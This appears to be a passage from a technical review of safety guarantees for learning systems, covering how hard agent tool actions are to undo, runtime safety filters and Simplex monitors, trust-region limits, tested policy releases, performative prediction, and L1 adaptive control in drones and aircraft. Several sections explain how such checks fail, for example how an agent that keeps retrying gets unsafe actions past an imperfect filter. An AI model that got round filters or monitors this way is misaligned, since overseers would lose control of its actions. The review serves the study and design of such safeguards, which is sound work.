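In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) roughly classified 536 tools that connect agents to outside software by how hard their effects are to undo. The lowest class had 333 tools, mainly ones that only read. Of the other 203, only 31 allowed an exact return to the earlier state, and 115 were in the highest class, which includes disclosing information to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, the review raised 67 ratings and lowered six, so exact recovery may be even rarer. The counts also don't show how often agents use each tool.

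Undoing an action can cause damage of its own. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased what someone else had added since. For similar reasons, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that checks before an action runs are often safer than checks afterwards.

Irreversible errors also undermine most learning theory, which assumes that a learner can try things and make up for its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. The agent can't know in advance which is which, and can find out only by trying one.

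Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn reward, provided that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones.

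That result is encouraging, but the guarantee improves very slowly when situations differ in many ways. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps for n = 1 and about 4 million times as many for n = 10. Pandya and colleagues' driving model represents each situation with 370 × 1,024 numbers. Unless a few quantities capture most of what matters, the bound guarantees little for an agent that works from text.

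### Comparing the learner with a fixed system

Ortega and Panteley's objection to L1 control also applies to any safety guarantee that holds whatever the learner does. Such a guarantee would still hold if a random number generator replaced the learner, so it must come from the filter, the limit or the baseline. As with the L1 flights, the learner should be tested on whether it does better than a fixed system with the same protection.

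Runtime safety filters are a good case for trying this out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes them as separately designed components that sit between a controller and the system it controls and intervene when necessary. In the terms used here, they are action limits. One common form, the Simplex architecture, has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller known to be safe, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the monitor switches to the safe controller when the learned controller proposes an action that could, within one step, put the system in a state from which the safe controller might not recover.

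Wan and colleagues prove that such a filter can protect against any learner, including a hostile one swapped in halfway through. They assume that the learner cannot bypass the filter, that engineers have certified the fallback, and that the filter's set of permitted actions is unlikely to contain even one unsafe action. Under these assumptions, the learner affects only how often the filter intervenes and how well the job gets done. The risk still accumulates with each action, so if the filter's chance of error is one in a million per action, the bound on the total risk reaches 5% after 50,000 actions, not counting the risk that the fallback fails.

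The condition on the whole set rules out the common practice of testing each proposed action separately. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and the agent proposes only unsafe ones. If it submits a new action after every refusal, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the agent has no intention of defeating the test, because planners normally retry after a refusal.

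### Room to improve inside the limits

L1 control leaves its learner almost no room to improve on a fixed controller. A safety filter leaves more room because it rules out only some states and actions. The learner can choose freely among the rest, and some of those choices are much better than others.

Mao and colleagues' design shows how this works in a robot that keeps learning. They set safety limits on quantities such as the robot's heading and mark out a smaller region inside them. The learner controls the robot within the smaller region. When the robot reaches the edge of that region, a controller based on a physical model takes over, steers it back and returns control to the learner. The gap between the region and the safety limits allows for delays in computing and in the motors. The learner also trains on recordings of these takeovers, so it still learns from what happens near the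 limits.

A filter could still reduce the learner's reward by blocking too many actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained with a perfect filter can reach the same long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. A perfect filter steps in only if an action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.

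The experiments tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each action in advance and checked that the robot could still stop afterward. It allowed no collisions in five training runs of each task, and the trained robot performed as well as or better than robots trained without a filter. Another filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some collisions, but fewer than occurred with no filter.

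The learner contributed to these results, because it improved while the filter stayed the same. But the results don't show that it should go on learning. The tasks never changed, so once performance levelled off, a frozen copy behind the same filter would have done just as well. The theorem also assumes an unchanging world, a perfect filter and a safe starting point. Continual learning is most useful when the world changes, but the filter may then be out of date too. For example, a filter computed for dry roads will underestimate braking distances on ice.

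Real filters are also imperfect. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call existing designs overly conservative. If a filter hands control to the fallback most of the time, the system behaves much like the fallback, and the learner again adds little. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can fail along with the planner if both rely on the same faulty sensor or model.

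The fallback is the hardest part to supply for language-model agents. Many existing safeguards refuse to act, but as Pandya and colleagues point out, refusing to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes the crash. They trained a small language model to recognise danger and choose a way out, using only text descriptions of a simulated road. With this model choosing every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller that saw the true state. However, the model flagged only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover, so it falls well short of the certified fallback that the proofs require.

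The control method needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably and a safety rule that stays fixed. Few offices could provide either for the work they give to agents. Stopping is also often a poor fallback, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database can leave both copies incomplete.

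## Theorems on limiting how fast a learning system changes its behaviour

Several other theorems apply when there is a limit on how far, how fast or how often behaviour can change. Unlike safety filters, they don't need a rule that separates safe states from unsafe ones. They show where the learning ends up or how much performance the system can lose on the way. Most belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

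### A fast learner with a slow policy

In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates how much reward the current policy will earn, and the actor is the policy itself. The critic's estimates go out of date when the actor changes, and the actor improves only if the estimates are good. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs like this in which one part moves much faster than the other. With x for the critic's numbers and y for the actor's, each step makes two updates:

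x ← x + a·H(x, y, new data)

y ← y + b·G(x, y, new data)

H and G are the corrections to x and y computed from the data. Both step sizes, a for x and b for y, shrink over time, but b shrinks faster, so b/a goes to zero. Eventually y hardly moves while x settles, so the joint problem can be split into two simpler ones. In the first, y is fixed and x settles at some value λ(y). In the second, x always equals λ(y) and y moves towards some y*. When each of these resting points is unique and attracts every starting value, x approaches λ(y) and y approaches y*.

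The original proof assumed that x and y stay bounded and that each new piece of data is independent of the last. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves boundedness from other conditions. Their proof also allows data that depend on what came before, which is normal for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

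With shrinking steps, however, a system gradually stops learning. A continual learner needs constant steps, which leave some permanent error. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026) prove in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* that the average error of both parts is at most of order a + b²/a².

The term b²/a² comes from lag. A learner that closes 10% of the gap at each step, while its target moves by 0.001 per step, stays 0.01 behind. *Non-Expansive Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) shows that the worst-case error reaches this order even without noise.

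The term a comes from noise, and slowing the acting part doesn't remove it. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity whose true value is 2, using readings with a standard deviation of 2, and the acting part slowly averages the square of that estimate. The average should be 4. If the learner moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new reading, the average settles at 4.21 however slowly the acting part moves, because noise in the estimate raises the average of its square. At 1%, it settles at 4.02. If the acting part averaged the estimate itself, the noise would cancel out. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, prove that in linear systems the variance of the slow part depends only on its own step size.

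The learner therefore has to be fast enough to keep up with the policy but slow enough to average out its noise. The theorems cover only whether y reaches y*, so y* could still be a bad policy. For example, an actor whose critic is trained on customer ratings can be proved to move slowly to whatever policy earns the best ratings. Neural networks also rarely have the single resting point that the proofs assume.

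### Small steps from the current policy

A proposed policy may look better than the old one only because it was judged on data from situations that the old policy visits. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a system can safely move towards a proposed policy. The system follows a mixed policy, which takes the proposed policy's action with probability α and the old policy's action otherwise.

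Let A be the average gain from taking one action from the proposed policy and then returning to the old one, over the states that the old policy visits. Let m be the largest such gain or loss in any single state, and let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. The change in performance is then at least

(α/(1−d)) · (A − 2αdm/(1 − d(1−α)))

The first part is the expected gain. The second is a penalty for the chance that an action from the proposed policy takes the system to states the old policy rarely reached, where A is unreliable.

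If performance is on a scale from 0 to 1, with d = 0.9, A = 0.01 and m = 0.05, switching completely (α = 1) could lose as much as 0.8, even though the proposed policy looks better on average. With these values, the bound guarantees an improvement only if α is below 1.2%, and the best guaranteed gain is about 0.0003. Kakade and Langford note that a two-state system can attain the bound, so its pessimism isn't an artefact of the proof.

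Their algorithm repeats this step until no proposed policy offers a worthwhile gain. It needs to restart the system in states the designer chooses, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a deployed agent. When Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested it on a four-by-four grid in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, it did not change the policy once in 1,400 trial runs. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), nobody had yet extended the guarantee for each step to versions that approximate the value of states, for example with neural networks.

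*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) made the idea practical. It extends the bound from mixtures to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions, replacing α with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The practical algorithm approximates the theorem and limits another measure of difference, the KL divergence, to allow larger updates. By a standard inequality, the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence, so a KL limit of 0.01 lets a probability move by up to 7 percentage points in one update.

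Recent work applies the same bound to language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it as a common basis for several training algorithms, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the second paper, the theorem limits the change on the worst prompt, but the algorithm limits only the average change over prompts. An average KL divergence of 0.01 allows a divergence of 100 on a prompt that comes up once in 10,000, which is enough to replace the model's response completely. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a limit on how much performance can drop in a step whose average change is limited, but performance is also an average, so one prompt in 10,000 barely affects it.

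### Releasing a policy only after a test

Thomas and colleagues require a learned policy to pass a statistical test before the system acts on it. The operator chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose one candidate policy. It uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, and releases the candidate only if this bound reaches the minimum. The chance of releasing a policy that falls short is then at most δ.

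The split matters because testing many candidates on the same data makes it likely that one will pass by chance, just as an agent that keeps proposing new actions will eventually get one past an imperfect filter.

Since the candidate has never run, the gate must estimate its performance from runs of older policies. It gives more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce than the older policy was. If the candidate is twice as likely as the older policy to take each of ten recorded actions, that run gets a weight of 1,024. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, so it is hard to approve a policy that differs much from those already tried.

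In a standard test problem, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the gate could approve an improvement after 900 runs. A version that estimates the uncertainty by resampling needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. In the experiments, no version wrongly approved a policy more than 0.6% of the time, and the allowed rate was 5%.

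Later work tries to make such gates less conservative. Kallus (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, argues that weak tests make operators fall back on the baseline too often, and gives a method that tests several candidates while keeping the overall error rate at the chosen level. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learned policy leave some cases to the baseline, and the combined policy must then pass a test. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, this method kept wrong approvals at or below 5%.

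All of this assumes that the future resembles the recorded past. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that it often doesn't, and say that advertisers commonly retrain every day for this reason. The tests also consider only average performance. A policy that gains 1 point on each of 999 jobs and loses 500 on the next still gains about half a point per job on average, so it would pass with enough data.

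### Releasing rarely

A system that changes its policy only occasionally may lose reward. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total reward the learner misses compared with the best policy. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm for tasks with S states, A possible actions and H steps per attempt. Its regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps T, and it changes policy about HSA·log log T times. The log log T factor grows very slowly, from 2.6 at a million steps to 3.3 at a trillion.

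They also prove that no algorithm with regret of this order can make substantially fewer changes. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) shows that with even fewer changes, at most HSA/2, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The system keeps choosing worse actions because it has not tried enough actions in enough places to learn which are best.

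In an unchanging world, then, rare releases add almost no regret. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) studies the opposite extreme, in which an opponent can change the losses between attempts. With N policy changes, regret from the losses is at least of order T·√(HSA/N), so halving the number of releases raises this lower bound by 41%. Keeping regret to the order of √T requires a number of policy changes proportional to T. Most deployed systems fall between these extremes, in that their environment changes, but not adversarially.

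### When a model changes the data it learns from

A bank predicts that an applicant will probably default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use.

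A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. To find out when repeated retraining leads there, Perdomo and colleagues use three quantities:

- ε measures how strongly the world reacts. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between datasets is the average distance one would have to move the points to turn one into the other.)
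- β limits how fast the slope of the loss, the model's measure of error, changes when the model or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

Their theorem is that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

ε < γ/β,

this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. In a simple case, a model estimates an average that is itself 10 plus half the published estimate. Here β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Starting from 10, retraining gives 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20.

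Perdomo and colleagues prove that none of the conditions can be dropped. If ε reaches γ/β, or if the loss is not curved or smooth enough, retraining can fail to converge. They also give an example with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and every prediction is completely wrong. Forecasts of crowds at a restaurant could behave like this if people stayed away whenever the forecast was "busy".

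A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a biased coin, and the forecast itself shifts the bias. The forecast is 50% plus or minus θ. With a bias of 0.2 before any forecast and a reaction strength of 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25 and the model with the lowest error has θ = 0.33. The second model exaggerates the bias, but this makes the coin more predictable and so reduces the overall error. If the coin were a loan applicant, one could reasonably object to both models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when ε is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which an operator can search for the lowest-error model directly. One condition is that the reaction is less than half as strong as Perdomo and colleagues allow (2εβ < γ).

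How often to deploy the model is a separate choice. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares a greedy method, which deploys the model after every new data point, with a lazy one, which keeps training on data collected under the last deployed model before deploying again. Both converge to the stable model if ε < γ/β. Ignoring constants, the greedy method needs around 10,000 data points and 10,000 deployments to bring the squared error down to 0.0001. If the number of data points between deployments grows with the square of the number of deployments so far, the lazy method needs only around 100 deployments but a million data points.

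In their simulations, the greedy method did better when the world reacted weakly, and the lazy method when it reacted strongly. In another simulation, where a bank's applicants adjust their details to get a better score, γ/β was about 0.01. The greedy method was preferable at ε = 0.001. At ε = 100, far outside the theorem's range, the lazy method clearly did better, and longer waits between deployments helped further. If data are plentiful, infrequent deployment can therefore speed up learning as well as spare users from constant change.

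### Overshoot and drift

A model's effect on its data can reinforce its predictions, as in the bank's case, or counteract them. If an app predicts a quick journey, drivers crowd onto the route and slow it down, so the new data correct the prediction and may overcorrect it.

Call the distance from the stable model the deviation, and suppose that full retraining multiplies it by g. If the operator applies only a fraction α of each change, every release multiplies the deviation by

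1 − α + αg.

| Effect of full retraining | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = −2 (overshoots) | −2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| g = 0.5 (converges) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| g = +2 (reinforces itself) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The deviation dies away only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. With g = −2, this holds for any α below 2/3. With g = +2, the multiplier is 1 + α, which is above 1 for every positive α. Setting α = 0.1 slows the growth to 10% per release, so the deviation takes about seven releases to double instead of one, and after 50 releases it is 117 times its original size. Smoothing can stop overshoot, but it only delays self-reinforcing drift. The delay is useful if someone is monitoring for the drift and can correct it.

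The condition ε < γ/β doesn't distinguish these cases, because ε measures the size of the reaction, not its direction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that beyond this threshold, gradient steps of any size can fail in the worst case, which the row for g = +2 illustrates. Smoothing helps even in the example that alternates between 0 and 1. With a small α, the prediction hovers near one half, and the squared error drops from 1 to about a quarter.

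Releasing updates less often is a poor substitute for smoothing when the problem is overshoot. If an operator waits a year, retrains fully and then applies the whole change, α is still 1. With g = −2, the deviation still changes sign and doubles in size at each release, but this happens once a year instead of once a week.

Delayed feedback makes overshoot harder to prevent. With g = −2, the limit on α drops from 0.67 to 0.5 if the training data come from the release before the current one. The limit is 0.37 if the data are two releases out of date, and 0.11 if they are ten. Systems that learn from slow outcomes, such as loan defaults, therefore have to take smaller steps than those that learn from clicks.

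Changing the data is a more promising remedy for drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where only part of the data reacts to the model. If a share u is unaffected, the factor in the convergence theorem falls from εβ/γ to (1−u)εβ/γ. With g = +2 and 60% of the data unaffected, each full retraining multiplies the deviation by 0.8, so it shrinks toward zero. A bank could obtain unaffected data by giving some randomly chosen applicants a standard rate regardless of their score, although it would lose money on some of those loans.

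### How small changes add up

Many of these results limit a single action, update or release, and a deployed system goes through a great many of each.

If a mixed policy follows the new policy with probability α at each action, the chance that it follows the new policy at least once in t actions is 1 − (1−α)^t. Kakade and Langford use this formula in their proof. With a 0.1% chance per action, there is a 63% chance of following the new policy at least once in 1,000 actions. Keeping that chance to 1% would require an α of about 0.001%. An occasional action under the new policy may not matter for an agent that files documents, but a single one may cause harm if the agent can email customer records to strangers.

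*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* measures each change from the previous policy, as trust-region methods generally do, so limiting each update does not limit the total change. At a KL divergence of 0.01 per update, about 20 updates in the same direction can raise an action's probability from 1% to 99%.

The risk of a bad release also adds up across tested releases. The original paper by Thomas and colleagues bounded the chance of at least one bad release at 2δ, regardless of the number of releases. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ for k releases. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 releases. Keeping it at 5% over 100 releases would require δ = 0.05% for each release, and much more data for every test.

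The baseline each release is compared with also matters. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues fix the minimum at the initial policy's performance. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), each accepted driving policy becomes the baseline for the next, which raises the standard over time if the tests are right. But if a more lenient gate accepts any version that scores at least 99% as well as the previous one, performance can fall to 61% of its starting level after 50 releases without any version failing its test.

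Measuring change from a fixed policy prevents this kind of creep. Thomas and colleagues do this in part of their method by searching only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time and the new policy has a weight of one half, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time, regardless of how many updates produced the new policy. They introduced the restriction to prevent overfitting to small datasets and dropped it after the first successful release, because overfitting is a smaller problem when data are plentiful and preventing it no longer justified the extra computation. A designer who keeps the restriction for safety also permanently limits how good the policy can become.

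Even a fixed anchor limits only how often the agent departs from it. With a weight of 10% on the new policy, an agent can still take a harmful action one time in ten for as long as it runs. Guarantees about the system's state hold up better over time. If every action leaves the system in a state from which it can stay safe, as with the perfect filter that Oh and colleagues assume, later actions are as safe as the first.

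## Experiments with learned models behind a filter in robots and simulators

The theorems on two timescales suggest using a slow learner to improve a model and a faster loop to correct for the model's remaining errors. Engineers have built several such systems with L1 control as the fast loop. In some, the learned model's output passes through a filter before it reaches the motors. In others, the filter applies only to the fast loop's corrections, and the model's output goes to the motors directly.

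### Learning an aircraft's model in flight

Engineers normally build an aerodynamic model from wind-tunnel tests and simulations before they design the controller. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, by Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, describes NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, which did this work during flight. The system makes small test movements of the control surfaces, and software uses the aircraft's responses to refit the model five times a second. The main controller runs at 50 steps a second and uses the latest model to cancel the aircraft's natural dynamics. An L1 controller compares the measured rotation with the predicted rotation and corrects for the difference.

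Only the L1 correction goes through a low-pass filter. Each new learned model takes over without being tested first. The model sets the main controller's gains and its estimate of the forces to cancel, and both affect the control surfaces at the next update.

Ordinary L1 control uses one ideal model of the desired response, chosen in advance. In Learn-to-Fly, the software also derives the desired response from the learned model, for example by keeping the aircraft's estimated natural frequency and adding damping. An engineer who fixed the response beforehand, knowing little about the aircraft, might rule out better designs. But with Learn-to-Fly's approach, each update to the learned model changes the reference system, and switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one.

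Snyder and colleagues' proof rules this out by limiting how often switches occur. Each reference system has an energy-like quantity V that decays at a rate of at least λ. At a switch, V may jump by a factor of up to μ. If every model stays in use for somewhat longer than (ln μ)/λ, V still falls from one switch to the next. With updates every 0.2 seconds and μ = 2, for example, λ must exceed about 3.5 per second. The actual aircraft then stays close to the switched reference system, and faster estimation brings it closer. The learned model can therefore change what is guaranteed as well as the performance. The guarantee holds only while the models stay within a family that meets these conditions.

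*L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly* (Snyder, 2020) reports more than 30 test flights. In the hardest ones, a hidden feedback loop moved the left elevator and made a small uncrewed aircraft unstable in pitch. Neither the modelling software nor the controller had information about that elevator's movements, and the initial model wrongly described the aircraft as stable. With the feedback at its stronger setting, a remote pilot could barely control the aircraft with the stick at or near its limits. Under automatic control, the aircraft oscillated in pitch a couple of times, then settled and flew to its waypoints. The L1 correction was largest at the start and shrank as the model improved.

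Snyder and colleagues consider the L1 correction critical in those first seconds, when the main controller was still using the wrong model. That is plausible, but in every flight they describe of the unstable aircraft, L1 was switched on, so there is no flight without it for comparison. They flew the stable aircraft both with and without L1, and it tracked well both times. They note that this was not a fair comparison, because the learned models differed between the two flights.

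They also ran into the conflict between controlling a system and learning about it, which Feldbaum described in 1960. In simulation, a controller that rejected disturbances too well made it harder for the software to estimate the aircraft's dynamics. A fast inner loop that keeps a slow learner safe can therefore also reduce the evidence it learns from.

### A filter that opens as the model improves

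Gahlawat, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *L1-GP*, did put the learned model behind a filter. Their learner is a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function from measured points and attaches an error estimate e to each prediction. The learned correction f_L follows the prediction f̂ according to

df_L/dt = −ω·(f_L − f̂)

where ω is the smaller of ω₀/e and ωc, with further smoothing. A large error estimate keeps ω small, so an untrained model has almost no effect. As e shrinks, ω rises towards ωc, the bandwidth of the ordinary L1 filter. An L1 estimate covers whatever f_L has not yet cancelled.

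The only test was a simulation of a drone's rotation, with ωc = 80 radians per second. The learner took one measurement a second and updated its model every ten seconds. Over time, f_L took over most of the correction from the L1 estimate. At 35 seconds, the simulation replaced the unknown forces with different ones. The L1 estimate compensated at once, and the drone stayed stable.

The delay margin was about 20 milliseconds with or without learning. The formula for the simplified L1 loop, 1.57/ωc, gives the same figure, so the filter sets the margin here. The learner can also add little to performance. If its model became perfect and ω reached ωc, the control signal would be that of the L1 reference system, which the L1 controller already approximates without a Gaussian process. Gahlawat and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they aimed to show that learning does no harm, leaving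 better performance to later work.

The sudden change also exposes a weakness in using e to decide how far to trust the model. In the simulation, e depends on where the drone has collected data, not on whether the model's predictions were correct. When new forces appear in familiar conditions, e therefore stays small and the filter still lets through predictions from a model that is now wrong. The L1 estimate could compensate because f_L never changes faster than the L1 filter can follow.

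A follow-up, *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes* (2020), puts the learned model in the predictor and sets the L1 controller's constants from the uncertainty that remains after learning, so its guarantee depends on the learned model.

### Adding L1 control to a frozen policy

In *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained policies under normal conditions, froze them before deployment, and added an L1 controller to make a changed machine behave like the original. The hardware tests used a Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor at only one joint, which had to swing up and balance. The six test conditions were the normal machine and five changes, such as a weakened motor, added weights or a rubber band pulling on the arm.

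| Training method | Conditions passed alone | Conditions passed with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO, which learns a model of the machine | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Soft actor-critic, which learns without a model | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Soft actor-critic with randomly varied physics | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In Cheng and colleagues' table, varied training alone achieved as much as L1 control did with the ordinary soft actor-critic policy. The table gives only one success or failure for each combination, so it doesn't show how reliable the results are.

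The filter can have contributed only a little. At its usual bandwidth of 150 radians per second, with a new estimate every 5 milliseconds, its output moved 53% of the way to each estimate before the next one arrived. For the policy trained on varied physics, the team lowered the bandwidth to 100 radians per second in the normal condition to avoid large vibrations near the upright position. That policy already reacted strongly, and a higher filter bandwidth added to its gain.

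Their proof bounds the error of the disturbance estimate while the state and control signal stay within known limits, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The bound still depends on the policy, because a policy that responds more steeply to the state makes the disturbance harder to estimate. L1 control also can't directly cancel a force that no actuator opposes. In simulated flights, it brought a drone close to its ideal path after changes in mass or propeller strength, but not in a side wind, which a drone can resist only by tilting first.

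### Learned features with fast coefficients

In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 12 minutes of drone flight in six wind speeds to learn features of the airflow that all winds share. In flight, the network stays frozen and the controller adjusts only a short list of coefficients that combine the features. The controller uses the resulting force estimate in the control signal without an output filter.

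The drone flew six laps of a figure-eight in each wind. The table gives its mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, around 8.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains with an accumulated-error term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
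| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The method in the third row keeps the adaptation rule and removes only the network, so this is a better test of learning than most. The network reduced the error by a third on average across the five winds. It helped even at 12.1 metres per second, although the training winds reached only 6.1. A network trained on a different, much lighter drone did nearly as well. This learner could predict how the force would change as the drone turned, whereas the simpler methods, with only a fast estimate, had to measure the change first.

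L1 control clearly beat the fixed controller in moderate and varying winds. This doesn't contradict Ortega and Panteley, because the fixed controller had a slow accumulated-error term and was not the PI controller that the L1 controller approaches in the limit.

The learned features also affect the guarantee. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's position error shrinks to within a bound that grows with sensor noise, how fast the wind changes, and how badly the features fit the true force. The drone stays stable even with poor features, but the bound can become too loose to be useful.

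### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone whose whole policy keeps learning. Every 3 seconds the system refits a model of the drone, and every 5 seconds it retrains the policy in a simulator containing that model. The drone then flies the new policy immediately, with no filter or test in between.

In simulation, the new system hovered from eight starting positions under a constant push, stronger than any the rival learned policy, DATT, had met in training. Its final error was 0.11 metres, compared with 0.23 for DATT, 0.55 for a planner using L1 estimates, and 1.23 for the new system's policy without adaptation. On a figure-eight with the same push, DATT crashed, and the new system's error was half that of the L1 planner. The L1 planner did better on a circle with a weak push, with an error of 0.10 metres against 0.14 for the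 new system. The L1 planner's large hovering error is odd, because a low-pass filter lets a constant correction through in full. The planner or its tuning may have caused the error.

When the push reversed every 15 seconds, the policy took up to two updates, or 10 seconds, to relearn and recover. Pan and colleagues also flew real drones, including one with 37% extra mass in the wind of a fan, and saw similar recovery within two or three updates. They point out that the policy determines the data the model learns from, and compare this to performative prediction.

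Kotek, Procházka and colleagues (2026), in *L1-MPPI*, used the L1 controller without a learned model. Their drone simulates hundreds of command sequences and blends the best of them. Adding L1 control to this planner made little difference in normal conditions but halved the position error with an unknown payload. In flights with 35% extra mass, the full system had 39% lower error than the same planner with an online estimate of the mass. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) used a learned model instead. With a 35% payload, its adaptive neural model tracked better than a non-adaptive baseline.

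*Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control* (Dao and Le, 2026) reports the most careful comparison. An adaptive controller can look good merely because it works the motors harder, so Dao and Le simulated many controllers and allowed sensor noise to cause at most 5% more motor activity in each than in a standard fixed controller. Over six scenarios, their neural adaptive controller had a mean error of 46 millimetres, compared with 72 for the best non-neural controller.

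Dao and Le then removed the neural part, and the errors changed by less than a millimetre. The improvement came from a correction to the learning signal. Motors take about 20 milliseconds to respond, so a learner that compares the current command with the current acceleration treats the lag as a disturbance. Delaying the command by the same amount before the comparison removed this false signal and allowed higher gains. Dao and Le attribute the benefit to "high-gain compensation rather than parameter convergence", which is close to what Ortega and Panteley found in L1 control. When the limit also covered motor activity during manoeuvres, a controller with a disturbance observer and no neural learning performed best.

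### Target networks

Soft actor-critic, which trained two of the Pendubot policies, normally keeps a slow copy of part of itself during training. The technique became standard with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + d·max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, d is again the weight of a reward one step later, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The network's own estimates appear in this target, so every update also moves the target. A target network is an older copy of the network that supplies the Q in this formula and stays still while the main network learns.

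*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) used a target network, a copy of the learning network that supplied its training targets and was replaced every 10,000 updates. Training without the copy lowered the best scores in all five Atari games tested, from 317 to 241 in Breakout and from 2,894 to 823 in Seaquest. In four of the games, removing the store of past experience from which the network learned lowered scores more. *CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) steadied the targets by normalising the signals inside the network instead of using a target network, and matched or beat standard methods on simulated robots.

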